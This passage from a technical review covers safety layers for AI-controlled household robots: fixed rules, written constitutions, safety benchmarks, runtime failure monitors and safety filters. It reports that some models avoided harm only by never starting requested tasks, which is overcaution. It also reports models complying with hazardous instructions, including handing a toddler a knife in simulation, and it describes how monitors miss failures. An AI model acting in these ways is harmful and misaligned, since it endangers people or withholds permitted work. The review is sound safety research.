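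Thirteen runs are too few to establish that the real arm is safe. If the true harm rate were 20%, about one in 18 series of 13 runs would still be harmless. The four models with 11 safe successes all failed to complete the same two tasks, moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. In many of these trials the arm never started the manipulation, so it avoided harm by not doing work that a household robot's owner may want done.

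Zhu and colleagues didn't test the gates and the written policy separately, so it's hard to say which contributed more to safety. In their simulation logs, the task gate blocked about half of the unsafe requests. The planner, which had the policy in its prompt, refused the rest in the runs with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The policy text therefore probably provided a good share of the protection.

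Some of the remaining harm came from unsteady motion rather than from plans. Grok 4.7 struck the tabletop and the wrist camera this way, which the limits and filters nearer the motors should prevent. The commit gate also has a large gap because it covers only gripper opening and pouring. It would not stop a long skill from swinging a knife over someone who has just reached across the table.

### Principles written for the model

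The shared policy in that system takes an older approach, in which developers write principles for the model and rely on it to follow them. Sermanet and colleagues call such a text a robot constitution, and developers can put it in the prompt or use it in training. A principle such as "keep electrical things away from water" can cover a hearing aid or an electric toothbrush without anyone listing them. But the text only changes which outputs are likely, and it cannot block a command.

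Google's AutoRT, a 2024 system in which foundation models assigned tasks to a group of robots, combined the two approaches. It put safety rules in the prompt. Each robot also stopped automatically if the force on its joints passed a limit, and a human supervisor could turn the robots off with a switch.

Google has since built a series of benchmarks, ASIMOV, to measure how well models judge physical safety. The first, released with the work on constitutions, includes yes-or-no dilemmas that TensorFlow's *asimov_dilemmas_auto_val* (2025) catalogues. The second tests whether models can recognise the risk of injury, respect a particular robot's physical limits, and notice danger developing in a video. According to the summary in *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), every major model tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to combine the robot's limits,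 physics and images.

Those were models from 2025. In July 2026 Google introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a model that directs a robot by calling other software, including a VLA that carries out the motions. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says the test measures the model's ability to refuse unsafe calls, predict whether a task is possible, and ask a person for help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, also list monitoring the surroundings.

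Google's launch announcement gives no ASIMOV-Agentic scores and leaves them to a separate technical report, as Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, points out. Google did publish results on two related tests, for its new planning model, the previous version and two general-purpose models:

| Test | Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
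| Following safety instructions | 97.9% | 47.2% | 95.9% | 91.4% |
| Detecting people within 1 metre | 93.0% | 51.1% | 77.1% | 83.4% |

The previous version was about three months old, so the improvement was very fast. A 97.9% score still means about one failure in 48 cases, and 93.0% means about one in 14. Those failure rates would be unacceptable for a protective stop, but a system with these scores could be very useful in a layer above one.

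Models do much worse when nobody states the rule. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on RoboHarm, a September 2026 test in which three AI systems controlling real two-armed robots received hazardous instructions. They explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. *Inspect Robots* (2026) tested six models on four instructions from the same set. Four of the models usually refused to damage a human-shaped doll, but no model refused any of the other instructions more than 5% of the time, including some that could have started a fire.

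Good behaviour in conversation doesn't reliably carry over to controlling a robot either. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models six everyday scenarios, first as text and then with a simulated robot to control. The models were nearly always safe in text, but they often failed to understand their surroundings when controlling the robot. The small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so this rate is weak evidence of how often it would happen in a home. The results suggest that a developer can't clear a model for robot work by asking it questions.

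These results suggest that current models follow stated safety rules far more reliably than they detect unstated hazards, which is a good reason to write the principles down even if other mechanisms also enforce them.

### Worst cases and unforeseen cases

Fixed rules are strongest in the worst case. If the robot's facts are correct, the stove rule works every time, with any planner and however persuasive the request. Fixed rules also help when a model recognizes a hazard but doesn't act on it. In AGENTSAFE, a 2025 benchmark of simulated household robots, some models perceived hazards well but almost never refused the dangerous instruction. A fixed rule would have blocked the action once the hazard was among the robot's facts.

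Rules that prohibit specific actions miss hazards that nobody listed. A rule against putting soft toys on the stove doesn't stop a robot from putting a tea towel there. Engineers can instead list what the robot may do and block everything else. Eide and Holt, whose company Wybe Labs is developing a certification scheme, propose permissions that each cover one robot, one kind of task and one site. In their example, a care-home resident asks a robot for insulin. The robot should decline and call a nurse, because giving medication is outside its permitted tasks. Under such a list, unforeseen requests reduce the robot's usefulness rather than its safety, and a robot that can do very little won't sell.

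A list of permitted tasks can't determine whether a permitted task is safe at a given moment. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026, *Science Robotics*) argues that robots need layered guardrails that take context into account. The Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* illustrates why with a robot that tilts a kettle the same way whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Training a model to refuse bad requests doesn't help, because "pour the tea" is a reasonable request, and neither does a general rule permitting or forbidding pouring, because it treats both cases the same.

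The same article contrasts this with chatbot safety, which it calls absolute because a model shouldn't give anyone a bomb recipe. That overstates the difference, since the right answer to a question about drug doses also depends on who is asking. But the central point holds, because a robot's safety layer must locate the hand before the robot pours the water.

One way to add context is to have a learned model generate the rules and fixed code enforce them. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CORE that does this. CORE works out rules from the robot's surroundings as it runs, without a map or a list of rules prepared for the site. A hallway can therefore have different rules when it is crowded than when it is empty. Any guarantee about enforcement covers only the rules the model generates, so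 it offers no protection against hazards the model misses.

Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's layers to slices of Swiss cheese, none of them a perfect barrier. If a planner proposed something harmful in 10% of tasks and an independent check missed 10% of those, harm would fall to 1% of tasks. In Zhu and colleagues' system, the planner and the gates use the same camera images and follow the same policy, so they can fail together. In simulation, the system removed about four-fifths of the harm with GPT-6 Luna in control but only about a third with Gemini 4 Argon. A stove that reports its own setting, or a force limit in the joints, is less likely to fail in the same cases as the planner.

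The combination's guarantees depend on whether the learned judge can lift restrictions or only add them. A judge that can only add them may stop the robot needlessly or miss a hazard that no rule covers, but the stove rule still holds. If the judge can also lift restrictions, for instance to let the robot leave a lit stove and reach someone who has fallen in the hall, the stove rule is only as reliable as the judge.

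## What the safety layer can see: perception and runtime monitors

The safety layer has to detect most hazards in a home with cameras and other sensors, because they don't transmit their state the way some stoves transmit their setting.

Suppose a robot is fetching a mug, and a glass bowl stands in the arm's path near the edge of the table. Depth cameras often look straight through clear glass and measure the distance to whatever is behind it. The object detector finds the mug and a plate, but no bowl. The arm then moves sideways at 0.3 metres per second, and every check passes:

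- The safety filter has a constraint for the plate and none for the bowl. The plate is 25 centimetres away, so with α = 2 per second the gripper could approach it at up to 0.5 metres per second. The filter leaves the command unchanged.
- The joint targets are in range, change gradually and arrive on time.
- A 400-gram bowl slides across a smooth table under a push of little more than 1 newton, which is far below any force limit.

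The bowl falls off the edge, the arm delivers the mug, and the log shows no interventions. The filter's safety proof still holds, because it covers only the obstacles reported to the filter.

### Missed, misplaced and outdated hazards

The bowl is a hazard that perception missed. Perception can also give a wrong or outdated position for a hazard, and these errors are easier to handle.

The usual remedy for errors in a hazard's estimated position is a margin. If the cameras can misjudge a vase's position by up to 3 centimetres, the filter can treat the vase as 3 centimetres larger on every side, and the guarantee holds as long as the error stays within that bound. The margin reduces working space. An 8-centimetre gripper fits between two glasses 12 centimetres apart, but 3-centimetre margins around the glasses leave only 6 centimetres between them. Park and colleagues, whose filter protects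 everything except the policy's target, report that noisy depth data can make the fitted shapes too large, which makes the robot needlessly cautious, or too small, which lets it hit things.

For an outdated hazard, the margin has to cover how far the object may have moved:

extra margin = highest likely speed × age of the measurement

If the robot's reading of a hand's position is a quarter of a second old, the interval at which Agarwal's filter updated its hazard, a hand moving at 1 metre per second needs a safety margin of 25 centimetres. If the reading is a twentieth of a second old, the margin is 5 centimetres, so faster tracking gives the robot more room to work.

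Trackers also lose objects. When the arm blocks the camera's view of an object, Park and colleagues' tracker keeps the object at its last known position. That is sensible for a vase but risky for a child's hand, which may move while hidden. The arm may well be close to an object when it blocks the view. A safer tracker would keep enlarging the margin around anything that might move until the camera sees it again.

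Margins and tracking don't help with a missed hazard, because there is no detected object to enlarge or follow. It can help to treat space as occupied until a sensor confirms that it is empty, or to make the arm move slowly in unconfirmed space. These defaults work only when the system can detect that its perception is uncertain. They protect a cup hidden behind a cereal box, but not the glass bowl, because the depth camera wrongly registers the bowl's space as empty.

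Detecting the bowl probably takes a sensor that works on a different principle. Ultrasound reflects off glass, and touch-sensitive skin on the gripper could detect contact before the bowl moves far. Manufacturers can buy sensors certified for detecting people, but that certification doesn't cover bowls.

### When the policy and the filter fail together

A common-cause failure occurs when one fault disables two components at once. Suppose a policy and its filter each overlook a hazard in 1% of cases. If their errors are independent, both overlook it in 1 case in 10,000. If a tenth of each one's errors come from a shared cause, such as glare on a camera they both use, both overlook it in about 1 case in 900, roughly eleven times as often.

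A policy and a filter can share a camera, part of a network or training data. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that shared representations and data create this kind of failure. They also point out that an internal description of the scene can be good enough for the task but lack something needed for safety. For example, a policy trained to fetch mugs may not learn to represent a bowl it never has to pick up.

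Park and colleagues' filter accepts some sharing in exchange for speed. It reads one of the policy's attention heads, small parts of the network that weight some regions of the image more than others. They chose the head by recording all of them in four simulated runs and taking the one that focused most strongly on the object the arm was heading for. During operation, the filter chooses the target in three steps:

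1. A separate detector finds the objects in the image, and depth data give their positions.
2. The filter adds up the attention that falls on each object over the last few images and divides it by the object's area in the image, so that large objects don't win by size alone.
3. The object with the highest result becomes the target, provided that it leads by a clear enough gap.

Reading the attention takes only 0.8 milliseconds because the policy already computes it. The frequent updates matter most when obstacles move. With moving obstacles, the filter reduced collisions and achieved safe success in 55.8% of runs, averaged over the four groups of tasks, compared with 25.5% for the filter with a fixed obstacle position. With stationary obstacles, its safe success rate was slightly lower than the other filter's (56.8% against 59.4%). On the longest of those tasks, it collided in 42.5% of runs,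 compared with 23% for the other filter. All these tests took place in simulation.

The detector in step 1 is independent of the policy's network, but the choice of target depends on that network. Park and colleagues' data suggest that this choice is least reliable when the policy is about to fail. In 80 runs of the long tasks, they measured how strongly the head focused on the correct object early in the run. In a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one failed run, the successful run had the stronger focus 89% of the time. They see this as promising because a better policy would also improve the filter, but it also means that the filter is weaker when the policy is struggling and the robot needs it most.

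If the policy's attention is spread over several objects, the filter protects them all and the robot merely fails to grasp anything. It is more dangerous for the attention to settle firmly on the wrong object. Identifying the target from the user's instruction would avoid that, and giving the filter its own camera would further reduce what it shares with the policy.

### Scoring the policy's behaviour

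The link between attention and success suggests that the policy's internal signals could also be used for runtime monitoring. A runtime monitor observes the robot as it operates and raises an alarm, but does not choose commands. Many recent monitors evaluate the policy and leave evaluation of the scene to other components. They compute a score that tends to rise when the policy is failing, and raise the alarm when the score passes a threshold.

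The simplest scores use only the policy's outputs. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, compare successive action chunks. If a chunk has 50 steps and the robot executes 25 before switching, the old and new chunks both contain commands for the next 25 steps:

disagreement = average of (new command − old command)² over the shared steps

Suppose the old chunk would put the gripper at 10, 11 and 12 centimetres, and the new one at 10, 12 and 15. The disagreement is (0 + 1 + 9) / 3, or about 3.3. A value that stays high means the policy keeps changing its plan. ActProbe also measures how large the commands are, because oversized corrections often precede a failure. A small network trained on recordings of successful and failed runs turns both signals into a probability of failure in about 3 milliseconds.

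Another approach compares two versions of the policy. Policies such as π0.7 turn random noise into an action chunk over several small steps, and at each step the network outputs the direction in which to shift the chunk's values. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) trains a second version on the same data in a different order. While the first version builds a chunk, the second computes its own directions from the same intermediate points, and the uncertainty score is a weighted average of the squared differences between their directions. The training data push both versions towards similar answers in familiar situations but leave them more freedom to differ in unfamiliar ones.

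Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, train a second network to break the policy network's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. Software then names a feature if some fact, such as "the gripper is near the bowl" or "the gripper is about to close", holds almost every time the feature is active. The monitor's score depends on which named features have recently been active and how often they switch on and off. If the feature for closing the gripper comes on while the one for being near the bowl stays off, the monitor can report that the policy is closing the gripper too early. Unlike a score alone, this explanation points an engineer to the cause.

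### Setting the threshold

A low threshold catches more failures but stops more good runs. Most of these studies set it by conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs only recordings of successful runs. The developer notes the highest score in each of n runs and sorts these values from lowest to highest. For a permitted false-alarm rate p, the threshold is the value at position

k = (n + 1) × (1 − p), rounded up

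*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The threshold is the kth-lowest score, and k = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so it is the highest score of the 19. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the probability that the new run exceeds the threshold is at most 1 in 20.

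By the same reasoning, a 1% false-alarm rate requires data from at least 99 successful runs. At a 5% rate, a robot that carries out 40 tasks a day would still raise about two false alarms in that time.

Some tasks have phases in which a high score is normal, such as when the gripper makes contact, so *FailureSpot* (2026) varies its threshold over the run.

The method limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about missed failures. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) explains that a stronger guarantee would need recordings of failures, which can be dangerous or expensive to collect. The limit on false alarms holds only if new runs resemble the recorded ones. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) calls this condition exchangeability and describes its own error rate as approximate. In a home, even a new tablecloth can break this condition. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to make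 monitors more robust by including deliberately altered scenes in training and calibration.

Developers can also combine two scores. *Failure Prediction at Runtime* raises an alarm only if both its scores pass their thresholds, whereas *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises one if either of its scores does. Suppose each score catches 60% of failures and flags 10% of good runs, independently of the other. Requiring both cuts false alarms to 1% of good runs but catches only 36% of failures. Accepting either catches 84% of failures but flags 19% of good runs. Each rule mostly reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, so it can't make up for weak scores.

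### Error rates on real robots

Römer and colleagues ran the most informative real-robot test among these studies. A Franka arm put a bowl on a plate, stacked a bowl on three others, and placed a toy brick in a drawer and closed it. They added unfamiliar objects, such as fruit or a pan, to the background and recorded 152 runs, of which 85 succeeded. They set every monitor's threshold using 10 successful runs per task without the added objects, aiming for false alarms in about 10% of successful runs.

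| What the monitor measures | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between two versions of the policy | 60% | 13% |
| Unfamiliar observations, first method | 90% | 51% |
| Unfamiliar observations, second method | 98% | 60% |
| Spread of the chunks the policy might produce | 22% | 15% |
| Change from one chunk to the next | 4% | 17% |

The monitors that looked for unfamiliar observations flagged nearly all failures but also at least half of the successes, because the policy often succeeded with the new objects. Their false-alarm rates were five or six times the target, which shows that a conformal threshold can be badly miscalibrated when the scene changes.

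Disagreement between two versions gave the best balance. It caught 86% of failures with the bowl and plate but only 30% with the drawer. When it caught a failure, the alarm came on average after about half the duration of the longest run, which may be too late to prevent damage. Using four versions improved accuracy but added 251 milliseconds to a policy call that takes 170.

These rates would be frustrating in a home. If a robot attempted 1,000 tasks and failed at 50, the monitor would catch 30 failures, miss 20 and wrongly flag about 124 of the 950 successes, so about four out of five alarms would be false. An alarm like this could reasonably make the robot slow down or ask its owner for help, but it is far too unreliable to replace a force limit or a protective stop.

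Other results on real robots are weaker or rest on fewer runs. Huang and colleagues trained ActProbe in simulation and tested it on a humanoid picking up a pear and a milk carton. It was right in 11 of 24 runs, compared with 5 and 1 for two rival monitors. However, either always raising an alarm or never raising one would have been right in at least 12 runs, so this version hadn't learned anything useful for that robot.

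Ahmed and colleagues' monitor caught 99% of π0.5's failures in simulation and raised false alarms in 3% of successful runs. On a real arm that put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, its best version caught 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. In a cup-stacking task, it caught every failure on the second cup and none on the first. Their main monitors did not do clearly better than chance on the real robot, partly because the operator ended failing runs so quickly that the recordings contain little of each failure.

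All three studies count a run as a failure if the robot doesn't complete the task. If the arm sweeps a glass bowl off the table but still delivers the mug, the run counts as a success and could help set the threshold. Two versions of a policy trained on the same data may also agree on a path through the bowl. These monitors can therefore supplement hazard detection but can't replace it. Kim and colleagues say that methods that intervene when a policy is uncertain are immature, and the measured error rates support this.

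### Learning the safe set from images

Some harms are hard to express as a distance even when the cameras see everything. Whether an open bag of sweets will spill depends on how the bag folds, where the gripper holds it and how the sweets shift, and nobody has a practical formula for that. A latent safety filter learns the safe set from images instead. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, build one in these steps:

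1. A world model, a network that predicts what will happen after an action, learns from recordings of the robot. It compresses each set of camera images into a list of numbers called the latent state.
2. People label recorded images as "spilled" or "not spilled". A second network learns a function ℓ that is positive for latent states without a spill and negative for those with one.
3. A third network learns by trial and error inside the world model. It estimates a safety value for each action, which is the lowest ℓ that would follow if the robot took that action and then did its best to avoid a spill.
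4. While the robot runs, the filter samples thousands of possible actions. It keeps those whose value is at least a set fraction of the best available value, and picks the one most like the policy's command.

If the safest action has a value of 0.40 and the fraction is 0.85, the filter accepts any action with a value of at least 0.34. This is another form of the barrier condition, because it limits how much safety the robot may give up in one step. Checking 7,600 actions takes about 10 milliseconds.

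Earlier latent filters worked like a Simplex switch, with a learned controller as the backup. Nakamura and colleagues compared both designs on an arm that had to lift an open bag of sweets. They ran each design 60 times, 20 from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Never lifted the bag | Lifted without spilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
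| Smooth correction | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented every spill but didn't increase the number of completed tasks, because nearly every run that would have spilled now ended with the bag still on the table. The smooth filter steered the gripper towards a better grasp. From the starting position where the policy alone always spilled, the smooth filter lifted the bag safely every time, whereas the switching filter stalled in 90% of runs.

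The output of a network trained on yes-or-no labels tends to jump from "safe" to "spilled", so nearby actions get similar values until it is almost too late to prevent a spill. Nakamura and colleagues penalised steep changes in ℓ during training, which made the values fall gradually as a spill came closer. Without the penalty, the smooth filter did no better overall than the switching one. They also trained the value network on actions typical of the task policy, because a network that has seen only cautious actions judges others poorly.

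No spills in 60 runs is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true spill rate of up to about 5%, and all the runs used the same kind of bag. With labelled images, the method could in principle cover tearing or crumpling. It can't learn a failure that the cameras don't show, such as a pan that is too hot to hand to someone.

A latent filter is a fixed layer only in a limited sense. Its networks stop changing after training and its rule for accepting an action is explicit, so the same images and candidate actions always lead to the same choice. However, the candidates are sampled randomly, so the result can still vary unless a developer fixes the random seed. More importantly, unlike with an ordinary barrier function, nobody can inspect the learned values to work out which bags and grasps they cover, so Nakamura and colleagues claim no formal guarantee.

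Their filter also receives the same camera images as the policy, so glare or a blocked view can mislead both at once. A developer can limit the damage by enforcing explicit distance and force limits after the latent filter, using data from separate sensors. An error in the learned values might still cause the robot to spill the sweets, but it couldn't loosen those limits.

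## When corrections lead the policy into unfamiliar states

A filter that locates every hazard correctly can still make the task fail. Suppose someone asks a robot to put a sponge in a basket, and a box stands between the two. In the demonstrations, the gripper always went straight to the basket. The filter pushes the gripper 10 centimetres to the left of the box, where the wrist camera's view is unlike any in the demonstrations, so the policy's next command is less reliable. That command may steer the gripper back towards the straight path, which the box blocks, and the filter intervenes again. If this keeps happening, the gripper can hover beside the box until time runs out.

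*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) uses the term "chattering" for the rapid form of this behavior, in which the controller repeatedly outputs actions that would violate a constraint, the filter repeatedly blocks them, and the robot oscillates.

### Two sets of states

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, describe the conflict as a difference between two distributions: how often each state occurs in the demonstrations (p_train) and how often it occurs when the robot runs with its filter (p_filter). Imitation learning reduces the policy's average error over p_train, but the robot's success depends on its average error over p_filter.

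Suppose the policy gives a bad command in 1% of familiar states and 30% of unfamiliar ones. If the filter's corrections put the robot in unfamiliar states 20% of the time, its overall rate of bad commands rises from 1% to 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%, even though the network hasn't changed. The real effect is probably worse, because a bad command in an unfamiliar state tends to lead to an even less familiar state.

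*Learning from Runtime Feedback Through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. In one simulated task, an arm must put an onion in a bowl without disturbing the bottles around it. The π0.5 policy succeeded in 81.3% of runs on its own and in 1.3% with AEGIS, the filter that keeps the gripper away from one named obstacle. The policy caused almost no unwanted contact without the filter, so there was very little to prevent. In one run described in detail, AEGIS corrected the gripper continuously from step 40 to step 88, and the run timed out at step 309.

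Unfamiliar states are only part of the explanation here. The onion was so close to the bottles that corrections away from the bottles also pulled the gripper away from the onion. If a filter blocks every path to the target, more training will not let the policy reach it.

### Braking along the intended path

A robot that slows down without leaving its path stays in places the demonstrations covered. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* turns this idea into a method called path-consistent safety filtering (PACS):

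1. The policy outputs an action chunk whose entries are small changes in joint angles. Software adds them to the current angles to get a series of waypoints. On the real arm, it uses the first six steps, or about 0.2 seconds of motion.
2. A planner finds the fastest smooth motion through all the waypoints that respects the joints' limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes).
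3. Up to a thousand times a second, the filter measures the positions of people and moving objects. It takes the next short piece of the planned motion and adds a stop along the same path.
4. It calculates all the space the arm could occupy during that motion and all the space a person could reach in the same time. The calculation allows for sensor delay, measurement errors and the person's highest speed.
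5. If the two spaces don't overlap, the arm carries out the piece. If they do, it may still go ahead where the task permits gentle contact and the arm's kinetic energy is below a limit. Otherwise it follows the last stop that passed the check.

As in Black-Box Simplex, the arm always has a verified stop available, provided that the measurements stay within their assumed errors.

Braking could create an unfamiliar state if the policy had only seen the arm moving at normal speed. The researchers therefore gave the real arm's policy images and joint angles but no speeds, so it receives the same inputs whether the arm has stopped halfway to the box or is passing through that point.

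The first tests of PACS used three simulated tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can, and fitting a square nut over a peg. A ball moved around the table in fixed patterns while the arm worked. Each figure is the success rate over 100 runs.

| Method | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, no filter | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| PACS planner, filter off | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
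| Barrier-function filter | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| PACS, no contact allowed | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| PACS, gentle contact allowed | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

Braking barely affected success, which was about 70% with the filter on or off. Success had already dropped from 91% to 70% before any braking. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to small errors in converting gripper positions into joint angles, which matter most when fitting the nut. Planning through the whole chunk was also important, since a version that planned a separate motion for each action averaged 44% at best.

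The barrier function's 4% is so low that it is probably due more to this set-up than to barrier functions in general. The ball kept crossing the area where the arm had to work, and each time the filter pushed the arm off its path.

The next tests used a real Franka arm and policies trained on 50 demonstrations per task. In the sorting task, the arm put two red blocks in a box while a person took away three green ones, and no contact was allowed. In the handover task, it took a block from a person's moving hand. In the feeding task, it put a fork with food into a mouth and pulled the fork out. The measured feeding runs used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, and the researchers then tried the task with a real person.

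The energy limit was 0.265 joules for a hand free to move, 0.014 for a trapped hand and 0.001 for the face, where the fork might hit an eye. If the arm's effective mass is about 5.5 kilograms, as in the earlier collision example, these limits correspond to speeds of about 31, 7 and 2 centimetres per second.

| Task and policy | Success, filter off | Success, PACS | Time in violation, filter off |
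|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% |

Each row covers 30 runs per setting. With PACS there were no violations, so every success was safe. When the filter was off, every run contained a violation, and safe success was zero. A violation means that contact was possible while the arm had too much energy, whether or not it touched anyone. The filter applies the same test, so the lack of violations with PACS mainly confirms that the filter works as designed.

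On the sorting task, the policy succeeded in 43% of runs with a barrier-function filter and 80% with PACS. Plots of the gripper's path show that the barrier function did worse because it often pushed the arm outside the region the demonstrations covered, and the policy struggled to recover. Successful runs also took a little longer with the barrier function, at 35.8 seconds against 32.6 with PACS.

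One large limitation of PACS is that braking can't take the robot around an obstacle. In all three tasks, the person eventually moves or is the goal. But if a milk carton stands in the path, the arm stops in front of it and stays there unless the policy chooses another route. The researchers leave stationary and nearly stationary obstacles, which are common on kitchen tables, to future work.

### Teaching the policy more than one way round

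Huang and colleagues take the opposite approach with InteR-VLA. They use a barrier filter built like AEGIS, which may push the robot off its path. They change only the training data, so that the demonstrations prepare the policy for the states it will encounter there.

Every policy starts with 50 ordinary demonstrations of a task. The researchers then add 150 more of one of three kinds:

- "Normal" demonstrations take the direct path, with obstacles in view but out of the way.
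- "Diverse" demonstrations have no obstacles, but the person guiding the arm takes curved paths or paths shifted to the left or right.
- "Multi" demonstrations have an obstacle on the direct path, and the person goes over it or round either side.

Their argument for the extra data uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which they define as the sum over all states of the absolute difference in probability. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no state in common. If a fraction β of the data is of the new kind, the distance from the mixture to p_filter is at most

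(1 − β) × distance from the ordinary data + β × distance from the new data

Here β is 150/200, or 0.75. If the ordinary data were 1.8 from p_filter and the new data 1.2, the mixture would be at most 0.25 × 1.8 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 1.35 from p_filter. Adding new data therefore improves coverage if the new data are closer to p_filter than the old data are.

The algebra is sound, but the conclusion depends mostly on that "if". Nobody can measure p_filter before the robot runs. The proof also treats p_filter as fixed, although it depends on the policy and changes with retraining. Better coverage makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The case for the method therefore rests on the experiments.

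A Franka arm had to put a sponge in a basket or push a drawer shut, with an obstacle on the direct path in every run. The table gives safe success over 20 runs for π0.5 and for GR00T N1.5, a VLA from Nvidia.

| Task and policy | Normal data, no filter | Normal data, filter | Diverse data, filter | Multi data, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
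| Drawer, π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The rise in safe success from 0% to as much as 90% had two causes. Without a filter, the arm hit the obstacle every time. Adding the filter ended the collisions but raised safe success only to between 5% and 40%. The new demonstrations accounted for the rest. Because the filter and the amount of data stayed the same, that second gain is the clearest evidence that unfamiliar states cause many of the failures.

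Policies trained on either kind of new data also handled obstacles of new sizes, types and positions, beating those trained on normal data by at least 20 percentage points. With two obstacles at once, or with an oddly shaped gooseneck object, π0.5 finished safely in at least 55% of runs after training on the new data, compared with 5% or less after training on normal data.

Collecting 150 extra demonstrations for every household chore would be expensive, but with only 50, π0.5 still reached 50% on the sponge task using diverse data and 60% using multi data. Combining 100 multi demonstrations of the sponge task with 100 normal demonstrations of the drawer task also raised safe success on the drawer from 5% to 65%. The policy had apparently learned something about continuing after a detour that carried over from one task to the other. However, all the obstacles were stationary, and the filter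 guarded only the gripper.

### Training with the filter running

In reinforcement learning, developers can remove the difference between training and deployment states more directly by running the filter during training, so that the policy learns from the states it will meet under the filter.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues examine three changes to ordinary training, using a small drone and a predictive safety filter. The filter corrects every action the policy tries. Training episodes start only in states from which the filter can find a safe plan. And the policy loses reward for each correction:

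reward = task reward − α × ‖proposed command − corrected command‖²

Here α sets the size of the penalty, which grows with the square of the correction. If the policy proposes 0.3 metres per second and the filter cuts it to 0.1, the penalty is α × 0.04. These changes improved the drone's final performance under the filter, reduced chattering, and prevented constraint violations during training.

Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, add a filter that checks whether the robot could still stop. Their four-legged robot finds its way between obstacles with a laser scanner. For 120 laser readings, the filter predicts the clearance at 20 moments of a stopping manoeuvre, which gives 2,400 future clearances to keep positive. It combines these with its other limits through a smooth version of the minimum:

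soft minimum = −(1/κ) × log(sum of e^(−κ × margin) over all margins)

The soft minimum is never larger than the true minimum, so if it is positive, every margin is positive. A larger κ brings the two closer. With the soft minimum, the filter has one constraint instead of thousands, and a formula gives the closest permitted command. The check takes 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 30.5 for a program that handles the constraints separately.

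A formula also lets the training process calculate how the filter changes each command. Suppose the policy proposes 0.3 metres per second and the filter cuts it to 0.1. If the policy proposed 0.4, the robot would still move at 0.1. Training that ignores the filter at this point would credit the policy for a speed the robot never reaches. When Cinun and Hu made that simplification, success on their hardest unseen map fell from 61.4% to 6.2%, although the filter worked as before.

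In their experiments, removing the penalty for corrections lowered success on the easiest unseen map from 98.8% to 95.6%, but raised it from 88.6% to 94.4% on the middle one and from 61.4% to 76.2% on the hardest. A policy that learns to avoid corrections on familiar maps may overfit to them, so the penalty shouldn't be a default.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when developers add the filter only after training. In its simulated game, two four-legged robots each try to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers trained a filter first, then trained the players with that filter running and kept it on afterwards. These players won 76.5% of games and avoided violations in 90.0%.

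The researchers also added the filter to four kinds of player that had trained without it. Safety improved for all four, by up to 22.4 percentage points, but win rates changed by no more than 7.4 points and stayed far behind. In a second version of the game, with an attacker and a defender, one of these players won 46.0% of its games with the filter, down from 68.1% without it, and its rate of safe games hardly changed. The players kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter kept interrupting them.

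The robot also played a person ten times as attacker and ten times as defender. It reached the line in seven of its attacks and held out until the time limit in seven of its defences, with three violations in the 20 games. The filter is itself a neural network, so it offers no firm guarantee.

All these robots learned by trial and error, mostly in simulation and mostly on movement rather than manipulation. A VLA that learned to load a dishwasher from demonstrations would need a realistic simulator or a great deal of supervised practice to learn by trial and error.

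### Correcting the chunk while the policy builds it

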